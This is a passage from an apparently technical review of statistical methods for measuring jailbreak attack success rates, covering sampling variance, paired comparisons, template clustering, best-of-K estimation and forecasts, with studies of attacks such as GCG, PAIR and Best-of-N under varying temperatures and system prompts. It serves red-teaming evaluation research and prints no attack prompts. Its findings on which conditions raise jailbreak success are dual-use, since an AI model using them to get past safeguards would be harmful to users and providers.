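Given p, the average of m independent yes-or-no results for one request has variance p(1 − p)/m. Across randomly chosen requests, the variation in p adds V to the average of that quantity. The overall ASR is the mean of n such averages, so its variance is

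(V + W/m)/n,

where W is the average of p(1 − p). More responses reduce only the second term, while more requests reduce both. Miller derives the same split for evaluations in general.

Take a mean success rate of 0.3 and a V of 0.1. W is then 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.11. Four studies that each collect 1,000 responses have quite different precision:

| Requests × responses | Standard error |
|---|---|
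| 50 × 20 | 4.6 points |
| 100 × 10 | 3.3 points |
| 500 × 2 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.4 points |

For the same total number of responses, going from 100 requests to 500 nearly halves the standard error. With only 100 requests, even unlimited responses would lower it only from 3.3 points to 3.2. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also concludes, in a different setting, that for a fixed number of responses, variance is lowest with one response to each of as many prompts as possible.

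With one response per request, V + W equals the mean times one minus the mean, so the ordinary binomial intervals remain valid for a one-shot rate even when requests differ greatly in difficulty. They are too narrow if a researcher collects ten responses to each of 100 requests and enters 1,000 as n. In the example, this mistake gives a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 3.3.

Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove the randomness in responses. In his example, a model gives one-word answers, and its chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always succeeds on questions where its chance was above one half and always fails on the rest. W falls to zero, but V triples to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single sampled answer. The researcher therefore gains no precision, and repeats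 no longer help. Greedy decoding can also shift the mean. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the true rate is 67% under sampling and 75% under greedy decoding. Long responses don't follow this rounding rule exactly, but the warning applies to them too.

The advice to prefer new requests assumes that adding them takes no extra work, which is seldom true in jailbreak research. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) for GCG on one request at its default settings, and up to 60,000 for PAIR. A response of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes, so by this rough count one GCG attack prompt is equivalent in computation to 512 responses, and one PAIR prompt to at most 120.

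If an attack prompt costs as much as c responses, about √(c × W/V) responses per request gives the lowest variance for a given total cost. With the values of V and W above, that is about 24 for GCG and 11 for PAIR. A transfer study spreads the search cost over all its target models but needs new responses from each, so with ten targets the best number for GCG falls to 7 or 8. The 100 × 10 design can therefore be efficient when attack prompts are expensive to find, but it is wasteful when they are cheap, as with ready-made templates, or when a published set already exists.

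Researchers may also run out of requests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines this problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first, then new wordings of the prompt once all 200 questions were in use. A strategy of only adding questions stopped improving at that point. For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent to a new wording would be a second attack prompt for the same request, produced by a fresh run of the search.

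### These requests or requests in general

The standard error of 3.3 points for 100 requests with 10 responses each applies to a claim about harmful requests in general. For a claim about the model's true success rate on exactly these 100 requests, the requests are fixed, so V drops out of the variance, leaving W/(nm). The standard error in the example is then 1.0 point. The same data therefore give an interval of about ±2 points for this test set and about ±6.5 points for requests in general.

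In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. They evaluated 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

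A provider can use the narrow interval to check whether an update made a model worse on a standard set of attack prompts. A paper that calls one model safer than another normally makes the general claim. That claim assumes the test set is a random sample from a population that Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The interval does not include any error from this assumption.

A study that draws a random subset of a larger set to estimate the rate on the whole set falls between these two cases. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the formula, in which the between-request term is multiplied by one minus the share of the set sampled. With a random 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests and 10 responses each, the standard error in the running example falls from 3.3 to 2.9 points. The correction is valid only if the subset is random. Choosing the harder requests,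 or dropping those that seem badly written, changes what the rate estimates.

When the target is a fixed set, the number of responses can vary by request. Extra responses to a request that the model always refuses do not reduce the standard error, because the result is the same each time. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes Neyman allocation, an old method from survey statistics that samples each question in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. If half of 100 requests never succeed and the other half succeed half the time, giving all 1,000 responses to the uncertain half instead of dividing them evenly among all the requests lowers the standard error from 1.1 to 0.8 percentage points.

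In practice the researcher doesn't know these standard deviations beforehand and must estimate them from a few initial responses. A request with a 10% chance of success will show no successes in five tries 59% of the time, and the method would then give it no further responses. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which the noise from a small pilot made this kind of allocation less efficient than equal numbers. More careful schemes can still help. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,100 outputs between tasks and repeats on a programming benchmark. Its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. For jailbreaks, unequal numbers of responses also give some requests more chances than others to count as a best-of-K success,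 so the researcher would have to calculate that rate at the same K for every request.

### Comparing models on the same requests

When two models are tested on the same requests, a jailbreak tends to succeed on both or fail on both, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. A paired comparison, which takes this into account, can be much more precise. The variance of the difference between two success rates is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is positive if the same requests tend to be easy to jailbreak on both models, and zero if the models are tested on separate sets of requests.

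Suppose that attack prompts for 300 requests go to models A and B. The attack succeeds only on A for 45 requests, only on B for 25, on both for 45 and on neither for 185. The ASR is 30.0% on A and 23.3% on B, a difference of 6.7 points. An analysis that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% interval from −0.4 to 13.7, so the models might be equally vulnerable. The paired analysis calculates a difference for each request: 1 if only A fell to the attack, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the mean difference is

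√(((45 + 25)/300 − (20/300)²)/300),

or 2.8 points, and the interval runs from 1.3 to 12.1 points. To reach that precision with separate requests, the researcher would need about 510 for each model.

McNemar's test applies the same idea to a yes-or-no question. It uses only the 70 requests on which the models differ. If each of these were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 25 would occur about 2% of the time. In small studies, the exact version of the test limits how low this probability can be. If only five requests separate the models, it cannot fall below 6%, even when all five favour the same one.

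Pairing might also change the o1 result. Beyer and colleagues treated the two models' scores on XSTest as independent, although both models received the same 250 requests. Their counts imply 18 failures for o1 and 28 for Claude. If both models failed on 13 of the same requests, Claude alone would have failed on 15 and o1 alone on 5, and an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.12. If they shared no failures, the result would remain inconclusive. The published totals don't show how many failures the models shared, which is a good reason to release results for each request.

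Pairing helps little if most of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the responses, because that randomness is independent across models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this randomness prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging several responses to each request reduces prediction noise. Averaging therefore helps more in a paired comparison than in estimating one model's rate.

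Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired results and found that CLT-based intervals also contained the true difference too rarely in small evaluations, while a Bayesian model of the paired results did better. They add that pairing can increase the variance of the estimated difference if success on one model tends to go with failure on the other. In a transfer study, this could happen with attack prompts that exploit a quirk of only one model family.

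### How many requests a comparison needs

The power of a study is its probability of finding a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Miller gives a formula for the number of requests. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, it reduces to

n = 7.85 × D/δ²,

where δ is the difference that the study should be able to detect and D is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on one request. For separate sets of requests and one response each, D is the sum of the two values of p(1 − p). For paired requests, it is smaller by twice the covariance. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.4 between the two models' results, close to the 0.41 in the 300-request example.

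| True success rates | Separate requests, per model | Same requests for both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 291 | 176 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,091 | 656 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 268 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes almost four times as many requests. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes more requests than detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, even though estimates of low rates vary less, because the gap is 5 percentage points rather than 10.

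Typical test sets look small compared with these figures. If one model's true rate is 20%, a study with 50 separate requests per model has 80% power to detect a higher rate on the other model only if that rate is about 45% or more. With 100 requests per model, true rates of 20% and 30% would produce a significant difference only about 38% of the time. The measured gap must exceed roughly 12 points to be significant, so any significant result in that direction would overstate the true 10-point gap. Published differences from studies of this size will therefore tend to be exaggerated if researchers mainly report the significant ones.

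Beyer and colleagues discuss the case for small test sets: attacks are expensive to run, quick experiments speed up research, and 50 requests are plenty if a new method raises the ASR from almost nothing to nearly 100%. This holds for showing that an attack works, but comparisons between frontier models or between competent attacks usually involve smaller gaps. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each dataset include a small standard subset for development and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

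Miller also uses a worked example to recommend at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations. The example assumes that each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, and that there is no randomness in the responses. Using a D of 1/9, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. His assumptions actually give a D of 1/12, which lowers the number to 727. But jailbreak results do include randomness in the responses, which raises the requirement to about 3,600 requests with one yes-or-no result per model, or about 1,020 with ten responses from each. So 1,000 is still a sensible order of magnitude for differences this small. Of the common jailbreak test sets that Beyer and colleagues list, only HarmfulQA and CoCoNot are that large. They describe HarmfulQA as highly repetitive and note that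 not every developer forbids all of CoCoNot's harmful requests.

### When many requests share a template

These sample sizes assume that requests, or attack prompts, are independent. Repetitive requests violate this assumption, and so do attack prompts made from the same jailbreak template, because a template that a model has learned to recognise will fail for most requests at once.

Survey statisticians measure the effect with the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between results from the same group. If each group has k members, the variance of the average is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For example, if a researcher makes 300 attack prompts by applying each of 10 templates to 30 different requests, and ρ is 0.2 for prompts that share a template, the design effect is 6.8. The average over the 300 prompts is then about as precise as an average over 44 independent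 ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations within each group to the usual variance. The size of the correction depends on the data and is hard to guess. On the reading test DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on a set of maths questions translated into several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

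*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how unreliable scores and their intervals can become when test problems come from few groups. It uses GSM-Symbolic, in which each template is a school maths problem that yields many variants with different numbers. The standard deviation of a score based on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

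Qiu found that resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised coverage with 10 templates to 85%, still well short of 95%. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project form a group, resampling projects gave 53% coverage with two projects and 0% with one, because data from one group carry no information about differences between groups. Widening the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of a design effect estimated from other data restored coverage to at least 93% for one-attempt scores. For the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts, the counterpart of a best-of-16 rate, coverage reached only 76% with 10 templates, and Qiu advises researchers to mark such intervals as uncalibrated.

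Qiu's estimate of ρ for maths templates, about 0.74, should not be applied to jailbreak templates. Even within SWE-bench, ρ varied between systems, with a median of only 0.03. But the case of a single group has a direct equivalent in jailbreak research, where GCG can produce one string of characters that researchers append to every request. Testing that string on 500 requests gives a precise estimate of its success rate, but doesn't show how much the rate would change if the researchers ran the search again.

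Some studies apply every template to every request, as Angell and colleagues did with 33 strategies and 313 requests. Both templates and requests then form groups. Take a mean success rate of 30%, and suppose that the differences between templates have a variance of 0.03, those between requests also 0.03, and everything else 0.15. The variance of the overall average is

0.03/33 + 0.03/313 + 0.15/10,329,

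which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Treating all 10,329 attack prompts as independent would give 0.5. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from having only 33 templates, so a thousand more requests would hardly help. If the claim concerns only these 33 templates, the first term drops out and the standard error is 1.1 points.

Pairing can also help when comparing two target models. If a template is strong against both, its effect partly cancels in the difference. The templates still count as clusters, because one template may work especially well on only one model. Miller gives a formula for paired differences that accounts for this clustering.

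### Tables with many cells

Comparing many source and target models makes false positives likely. If no pair has any lift, testing all 380 ordered pairs of 20 models at the 5% level will still produce about 19 significant results. Comparing eight target models with each other takes 28 tests, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 76%.

Picking out the highest and lowest rates has the same effect without any formal test. Suppose that 20 models all have a true ASR of 30% and that each is tested on its own set of 100 requests. On average, the highest measured rate will be about 39% and the lowest about 21%. A reader comparing the two could easily conclude that one model is nearly twice as vulnerable as the other.

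The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 28 tests, each test's probability must be below 0.18%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less even if the tests share data. Keeping 80% power for each comparison then takes about twice as many requests, for example 352 instead of 176 to tell 20% from 30% on the same requests. Holm's method gives the same protection with somewhat more power. It applies Bonferroni's limit to the smallest probability and a slightly looser limit to each one after that, stopping at the first probability that is above its limit.

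For a grid with hundreds of cells, a researcher may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r at which the probability is at most 5% × r divided by the number of tests. It then declares the results ranked 1 to r significant. This method suits a search for promising pairs of models to follow up in other experiments, but a claim that one particular model is safer needs the stricter protection. A single comparison named in advance needs no correction.

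A hierarchical model takes a different approach and estimates all the cells together. For an attack prompt made from a given request on a given source and sent to a given target, the model might be

log(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + request + source + target + source-target pair.

The left side is the log-odds of success, which keeps every p between 0 and 1. The request term accounts for some requests being harder than others, and the researcher can add a similar term for templates. The source term describes how strong a source's prompts are across targets, and the target term describes how vulnerable a target is to prompts from any source. The pair term is the part of transfer that the source and target terms don't explain, so it is useful for testing whether two particular models share a weakness.

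The model treats the terms of each kind as draws from a common distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data. This pulls extreme estimates towards the average, more strongly where there is less data. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose the true success rates in a grid's cells average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and one cell has 12 successes in 20 requests. A simple version of the calculation moves that cell's estimate from 60% to about 45%. With 120 successes in 200 requests, the estimate would move only to about 57%.

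*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for such models and recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It argues that no correction for multiple comparisons is needed because one model estimates all the parameters at once. Partial pooling does make false alarms less likely, since it usually moves the most extreme cells furthest. But it doesn't guarantee a 5% limit on false alarms, and its protection depends on whether the assumed distributions fit. Two closely related language models, such as versions from the same developer, could have unusually high transfer that the statistical model wrongly pulls towards the average. Adding a term for models from the same family would reduce this error.

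Luettgau and colleagues infer that two parameters differ when their intervals don't overlap, but this rule can miss a difference. In the example with 300 requests, the separate intervals for A and B overlap (about 25% to 35% and 19% to 28%), yet the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. Researchers should calculate an interval for the difference itself, which a hierarchical model can provide directly.

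Keller and colleagues found that hierarchical models estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than simple averages but required more assumptions. The hierarchical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. The language models answered each question more consistently on one task, but its questions varied more in difficulty. For jailbreaks, separating these two sources of variation would distinguish language models that have equal one-shot rates but different rates under repeated attempts. Estimating the two sources reliably takes at least two responses to most requests, even where one response per request would be enough to estimate the one-shot rate.

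## Experiments that vary attempts, temperature and random seeds

Sampling theory predicts how much a success rate should vary by chance. Researchers can also measure the variation directly by changing one setting at a time. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, did this with four attacks. Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of a request until one works. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request, with TAP exploring several branches at once, and Crescendo works towards the request over several turns. The targets were five open-weight models from Meta, Google and IBM, three with about 1 billion parameters, one with 8 billion and one with 70 billion. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. The requests came from JailbreakBench, and each attack ran with five random seeds.

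Monteuuis and colleagues also changed the rule for success, counting a jailbreak only if the judge returns k harmful verdicts in a row. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary one-shot rate. They applied this rule during the search, to decide whether to accept an attack prompt, and again when they scored the finished prompt.

### Ten verdicts instead of one

Scoring with ten verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that ASRs based on a single verdict are biased upwards, and they recommend a k above 5.

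The paper doesn't make clear whether the ten verdicts are on ten responses or on one. In some places it describes k as the number of times the attack prompt must work, and in others as the number of times the judge must agree. The results point to the second reading. With the judge at temperature 0, the ASR was exactly the same at k = 1 and k = 10 in every combination, although the target's temperature appears to have been 0.5. New responses would have varied, so the judge almost certainly scored the same stored response each time. If so, the drop of 12 to 24 points measures the judge's inconsistency rather than how often a jailbreak fails when someone sends it again, which is the problem the study was meant to address.

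Requiring every verdict to agree also changes the estimand. Let q be the chance that the judge calls a given response harmful. A single verdict per response estimates the average of q, while the k-verdict rule estimates the average of q^k, which is never higher. Monteuuis and colleagues give an example with ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline, each of the three with a q of 0.5. One verdict per response gives an ASR between 70% and 100%, with an average of 85%. Requiring ten verdicts to agree gives 70% almost every time. This result is steadier, but it is more accurate only if the three borderline responses are really harmless. If a careful reader would call them harmful, the correct ASR is 100%, and 70% is further from it than 85%.

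The rule also magnifies a judge's misses. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Averaging the ten verdicts reduces noise from the judge without changing the estimand. The strict rule makes more sense for measuring how often an attack succeeds on every attempt, but then the judge should score a new response each time.

Monteuuis and colleagues contradict themselves on the effect of the judge's temperature. In their introduction, they list as a contribution the finding that raising it from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points. In their results, the same change lowers the ASR by 15 to 54 points, with the largest drop for Crescendo at k = 10, from 86% to 32%. The results are probably right, because requiring all ten verdicts to agree would produce a drop. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge still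 recognised each response counted in the 86% as a success just over 90% of the time. All ten verdicts would then agree for only about 37% of those responses, giving an ASR of 32%, whereas a single verdict would have given about 78%. A fairly small change in the judge can therefore cause a 54-point drop under the ten-verdict rule, and the effect on a single-verdict ASR may be much smaller.

A stricter rule during the search, by contrast, raised the final score. When the search required ten harmful verdicts instead of one to accept an attack prompt, the ten-verdict ASR was 12 to 30 points higher. Part of this gain comes from better selection, as when attack prompts must succeed several times on a source model. But Best-of-N could try up to 10,000 altered copies per request and stopped at the first that met the threshold, so a stricter threshold also allowed a longer search. The judge's temperature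 during the search changed the score by at most 8 points, except for Best-of-N with the larger judge, where the difference reached 30.

PAIR ranked ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, throughout. Monteuuis and colleagues infer that rankings are reliable whatever the value of k. This inference applies to the number of verdicts but not to the number of attempts. Changing the number of attempts reversed the order of two attacks in the experiment by Feng and colleagues.

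### Five seeds and ten requests

For most combinations, the highest and lowest ASR among the five seeds differed by at most 20 points, but for Best-of-N with the larger judge, the gap reached 50 points. The seed test used only ten requests, so a single changed outcome moves the ASR by 10 points. Monteuuis and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the spread, so the 50-point gap is limited evidence that a different seed can completely change a result.

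Chance could account for all of the variation between runs. If each of ten requests has an even chance of success in every run, the highest and lowest of five runs will differ by about 37 percentage points on average, and by 50 or more about a quarter of the time. The spread would be smaller for requests that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, which may be why most combinations stayed within 20 points.

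Their confidence intervals, calculated in an appendix, use a different count of 5,000 results, from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each, but JailbreakBench contains only 100 harmful requests. At an ASR of 50%, 5,000 results would give a margin of about 1.4 points, compared with 13 points for the 50 results from ten requests and five seeds. Even 13 points is too small, because it treats five runs on the same request as independent.

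Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three seeds when the absolute ASR matters. This is reasonable because each seed gives a new draw of the attack search and the responses, but extra seeds don't make up for testing only ten requests.

### The target's temperature

In Monteuuis and colleagues' experiment, changing the target's temperature from 0 to 1 moved the ASR by at most 18 points, with no consistent direction. They conclude that comparisons are robust to this setting and that it "need not be reported". But they argue the opposite in their methods section, where they give the example of a jailbreak that succeeds 10% of the time at temperature 0 and 40% at temperature 1, and complain that papers which don't report the temperature can't be compared.

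In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 7B against PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves handwritten prompts with a genetic algorithm) and LAA (which uses the probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens). With LAA, the ASR rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1.

If this test used 50 requests, as most of their experiments did, those figures correspond to 1 and 10 successes, with 95% Wilson intervals of 0.4% to 10.5% and 11.2% to 33.0%. Both runs used the same requests, and an exact paired test gives a p-value between about 0.004 and 0.012, depending on whether the one success at temperature 0 was among the ten at temperature 1. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain. The other attacks didn't follow this pattern. PAIR stayed between 0% and 18% with no clear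 trend.

The increase for LAA is also 18 points, the maximum that Monteuuis and colleagues found and dismissed. A change of 18 points does not alter the ranking of two attacks that score 90% and 50%, but on a model that resists nearly every attack, it multiplies the success rate by ten. The lack of a consistent direction does not make the effect harmless, because an effect that raises one attack's score and lowers another's distorts the comparison between them.

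A likely explanation for the LAA result is that greedy decoding always picks the most likely option. If an attack leaves refusal slightly more likely than compliance, the model will refuse every time at temperature 0 but sometimes comply at temperature 1. The papers that introduced the three attacks used temperatures of 1.0 for LAA, 0.7 for AutoDAN and 0 for PAIR. Combining their published rates in one table therefore compares attacks under different conditions, which is a strong reason to report the target's temperature.

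### The same attack under another system prompt

Park and colleagues were mainly interested in the system prompt. They created the attack prompts under each target's default settings, then sent them unchanged to the same model with a system prompt describing one of five personalities, such as an open or a conscientious person. None of these descriptions mentions safety. The targets were seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and a GPT-4 judge scored responses to 50 AdvBench requests at temperature 0. The results for LAA were:

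| Target | Default settings | Lowest of five personalities | Highest of five personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94% | 98% |

Park and colleagues sent the plain requests under every system prompt as a no-attack control, and none succeeded. The personalities alone therefore didn't make the models comply.

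In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities raised the ASR. That alone is weak evidence of an effect, because 97% of combinations would show at least one increase if every personality were equally likely to raise or lower the ASR. The large individual changes are more convincing. With all 520 AdvBench requests, the conscientious personality raised LAA's success on Llama 2 7B from 1.5% to 53.9%, so the jump from 2% to 58% on 50 requests was not due to the small sample.

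However, the jump didn't appear on two other test sets, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, where LAA scored 0% against Llama 2 7B under all six conditions. For those tests Park and colleagues used a judge that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, so the model must have refused every time. The effect of the system prompt evidently depends on the requests as well as on the model and the attack.

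The wording of the system prompt also affects ASR. Park and colleagues tested ten paraphrases of each personality description on Llama 2 13B, and for all five personalities the average ASR was higher than with the original wording. Agreeableness rose from 6% to an average of 18.4%, which moved it from below the default rate of 14% to above it. The five personalities still ranked in the same order by ASR, so their content has some influence, but testing one system prompt per personality gives a poor estimate of how much.

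Using temperature 0 probably made the LAA differences look larger. In the temperature test on Llama 2 7B, the ASRs for LAA under different system prompts were furthest apart at temperature 0 and converged as the temperature rose. With AutoDAN, they started close together and diverged. A study of system prompts at a single temperature could therefore find a large or small effect, depending on the attack.

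### A best-of-K rate from stored responses

Researchers who want to see how the ASR changes with the number of attempts don't need a new experiment for each number. They can collect m responses to every request, judge them once, and calculate the best-of-K rate for any K up to m. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe the standard estimator, which comes from research on code generation. If c of the m responses succeeded, the estimate for that request is

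1 − C(m − c, K)/C(m, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of K responses that contain no success.

With ten responses, one success and K = 5, the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 0.50, because half of the possible sets of five responses include the successful one. The naive method estimates the chance of success per attempt as 1/10, which gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 0.41.

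If the true chance of success per attempt is 0.1, the true best-of-5 rate is 0.41. Averaged over all the values that c can take, the estimator gives 0.41 and the naive method gives 0.35. The naive method also gave 0.41 in the example above, but c varies from one set of ten responses to the next, and 35% of sets would have no successes. Averaging over many requests shrinks random errors but doesn't remove the naive method's bias.

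The estimator makes no assumption about how the chances differ between requests. It does require interchangeable responses, which rules out attacks like PAIR that revise each attempt based on the last. It also requires m to be fixed in advance. If the researcher stops at the first success and divides one by the number of attempts, a request with a true chance of 0.1 will get an average estimate of 0.26.

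Researchers studying transfer must also define an attempt. Suppose that half the attack prompts for a request always work on the target and the other half never do. An attacker who picks one and sends it five times succeeds 50% of the time, while an attacker who generates a new prompt for each of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time. Stored responses to a single attack prompt can be used to estimate only the first rate.

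### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

The estimator can't go beyond K = m, so predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 requires an assumption about requests whose chances of success are too small to measure.

The success rate rises more and more slowly because the easy requests are broken first. At large K, its growth depends on how many requests have a chance of success close to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper about training language models by trial and error, describes two cases. If the density of the chances near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1), the share of unbroken requests falls in proportion to K^(−b), which is a power law. If the density vanishes quickly enough near zero, that share falls faster than any power law.

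A small experiment can hardly distinguish a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance. After 100 attempts, the first will have had no successes 90% of the time, and the second 99.9% of the time. After 10,000 attempts, the first will almost certainly have succeeded at least once, while the second will have had only about a 10% chance of doing so.

The most common forecasting method assumes a power law. The researcher estimates the success rate for each number of attempts K, up to the number made, plots the results on logarithmic scales, then fits a straight line and extends it to larger K. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points are not independent, because they come from the same responses, and that ordinary regression ignores differences in their precision. The data may also not follow a power law, or may do so only at values of K beyond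 those in the experiment.

The last problem can produce large errors. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after K attempts is 0.9/K + 0.05/K^0.1, where the first term dominates at small K and the second at large K. The share is 95% after one attempt and 13% after ten. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts 0.2% after 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives 2.6%, about ten times as many resistant requests.

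A researcher can instead fit a distribution to the chances themselves. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used a Beta distribution this way to explain power laws under repeated attempts. In a beta-binomial fit, the researcher counts the successes for each request and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^K over the fitted distribution gives the forecast for K attempts. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a range of plausible small chances instead of exactly zero.

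Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues had earlier sorted the estimated chances into bins before fitting a distribution. On synthetic data, this method estimated the power-law exponent with roughly a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line method. Kazdan, Schaeffer and co-authors later found that binning puts too much weight on very small chances, and they recommended fitting the counts directly.

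Feng and colleagues combine such a fit with the observed rate. If a share s of requests remains unbroken after n attempts, they predict that s × (n/N)^α will remain after N. For example, if 20% remain after 100 attempts, about 8.5% should remain after 1,000 if α is 0.37, and 13.8% if α is 0.16. At one point they associate a small α with rapidly rising risk, but their formula implies the reverse.

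To test the forecasts, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 attempts per request for 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. They drew 100 of the attempts at random and used them to predict the rate at 1,000. Four of the combinations show the range:

| Attack, target and judge | Actual rate at 1,000 | Naive forecast | Fitted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
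| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random text changes, Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench classifier | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |

The largest error, 6 points, is in the third row. Most of the other errors were underestimates, so a developer who relies on these forecasts will tend to think a model slightly safer than it is. The average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200. The method also worked for shorter extrapolations. For one combination, the forecast from ten attempts per request was 93.1% at 50 attempts, and the actual rate was 93.3%.

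The Beta distribution was compatible with the data in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, more requests than the distribution predicts succeeded almost every time or failed almost every time. The forecasts for these three were still fairly good, but forecasting over a tenfold increase in attempts is not a demanding test. A Beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some requests can never be broken, so the success rate levels off below 100%. Both versions could fit 100 attempts equally well and predict quite different success rates at 100,000.

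The forecasting errors also exclude the sampling error that comes from using only 159 requests. The small samples and the actual rates came from the same requests, so the test shows how well the method predicts further attempts on those requests. As an estimate for harmful requests in general, an 80% success rate on 159 requests has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than the average forecasting error. The simplest interval that Feng and colleagues propose doesn't include this margin, because its calculation assumes the observed rate is exact and allows only for uncertainty in α.

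With about 8,000 responses in total, Feng and colleagues found similar average errors for 159 requests with 50 attempts each (2.15 points) and 40 requests with 200 each (2.27 points). Kazdan and colleagues instead give more attempts to the hardest requests, because requests with a 0.25 or 0.75 chance of success per attempt will both almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of attempts is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2K − 1), where p is a request's chance of success per attempt and K is the number of attempts in the best-of-K rate being estimated. This peaks at p = 1/(2K), so for a best-of-100 rate, requests with about a 0.5% chance per attempt should get the most attempts. This allocation clearly helped on some synthetic data, but they found its benefit hard to isolate on real test sets.

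All these forecasts assume that each request's chance of success stays fixed and that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from refusals may do better than forecast, and a provider that blocks an account after repeated attempts may stop the attack well before it reaches the forecast success rate.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Monteuuis and colleagues varied one setting at a time and held the others at standard values, such as a temperature of 0.5 for both the target and the judge. This design can show that a setting matters and roughly how much at those values, but it can't detect interactions between settings. Park and colleagues found that temperature had opposite effects on LAA and AutoDAN, which suggests that interactions are common. Detecting them requires varying the settings together, for example by testing two temperatures under each of two system prompts.

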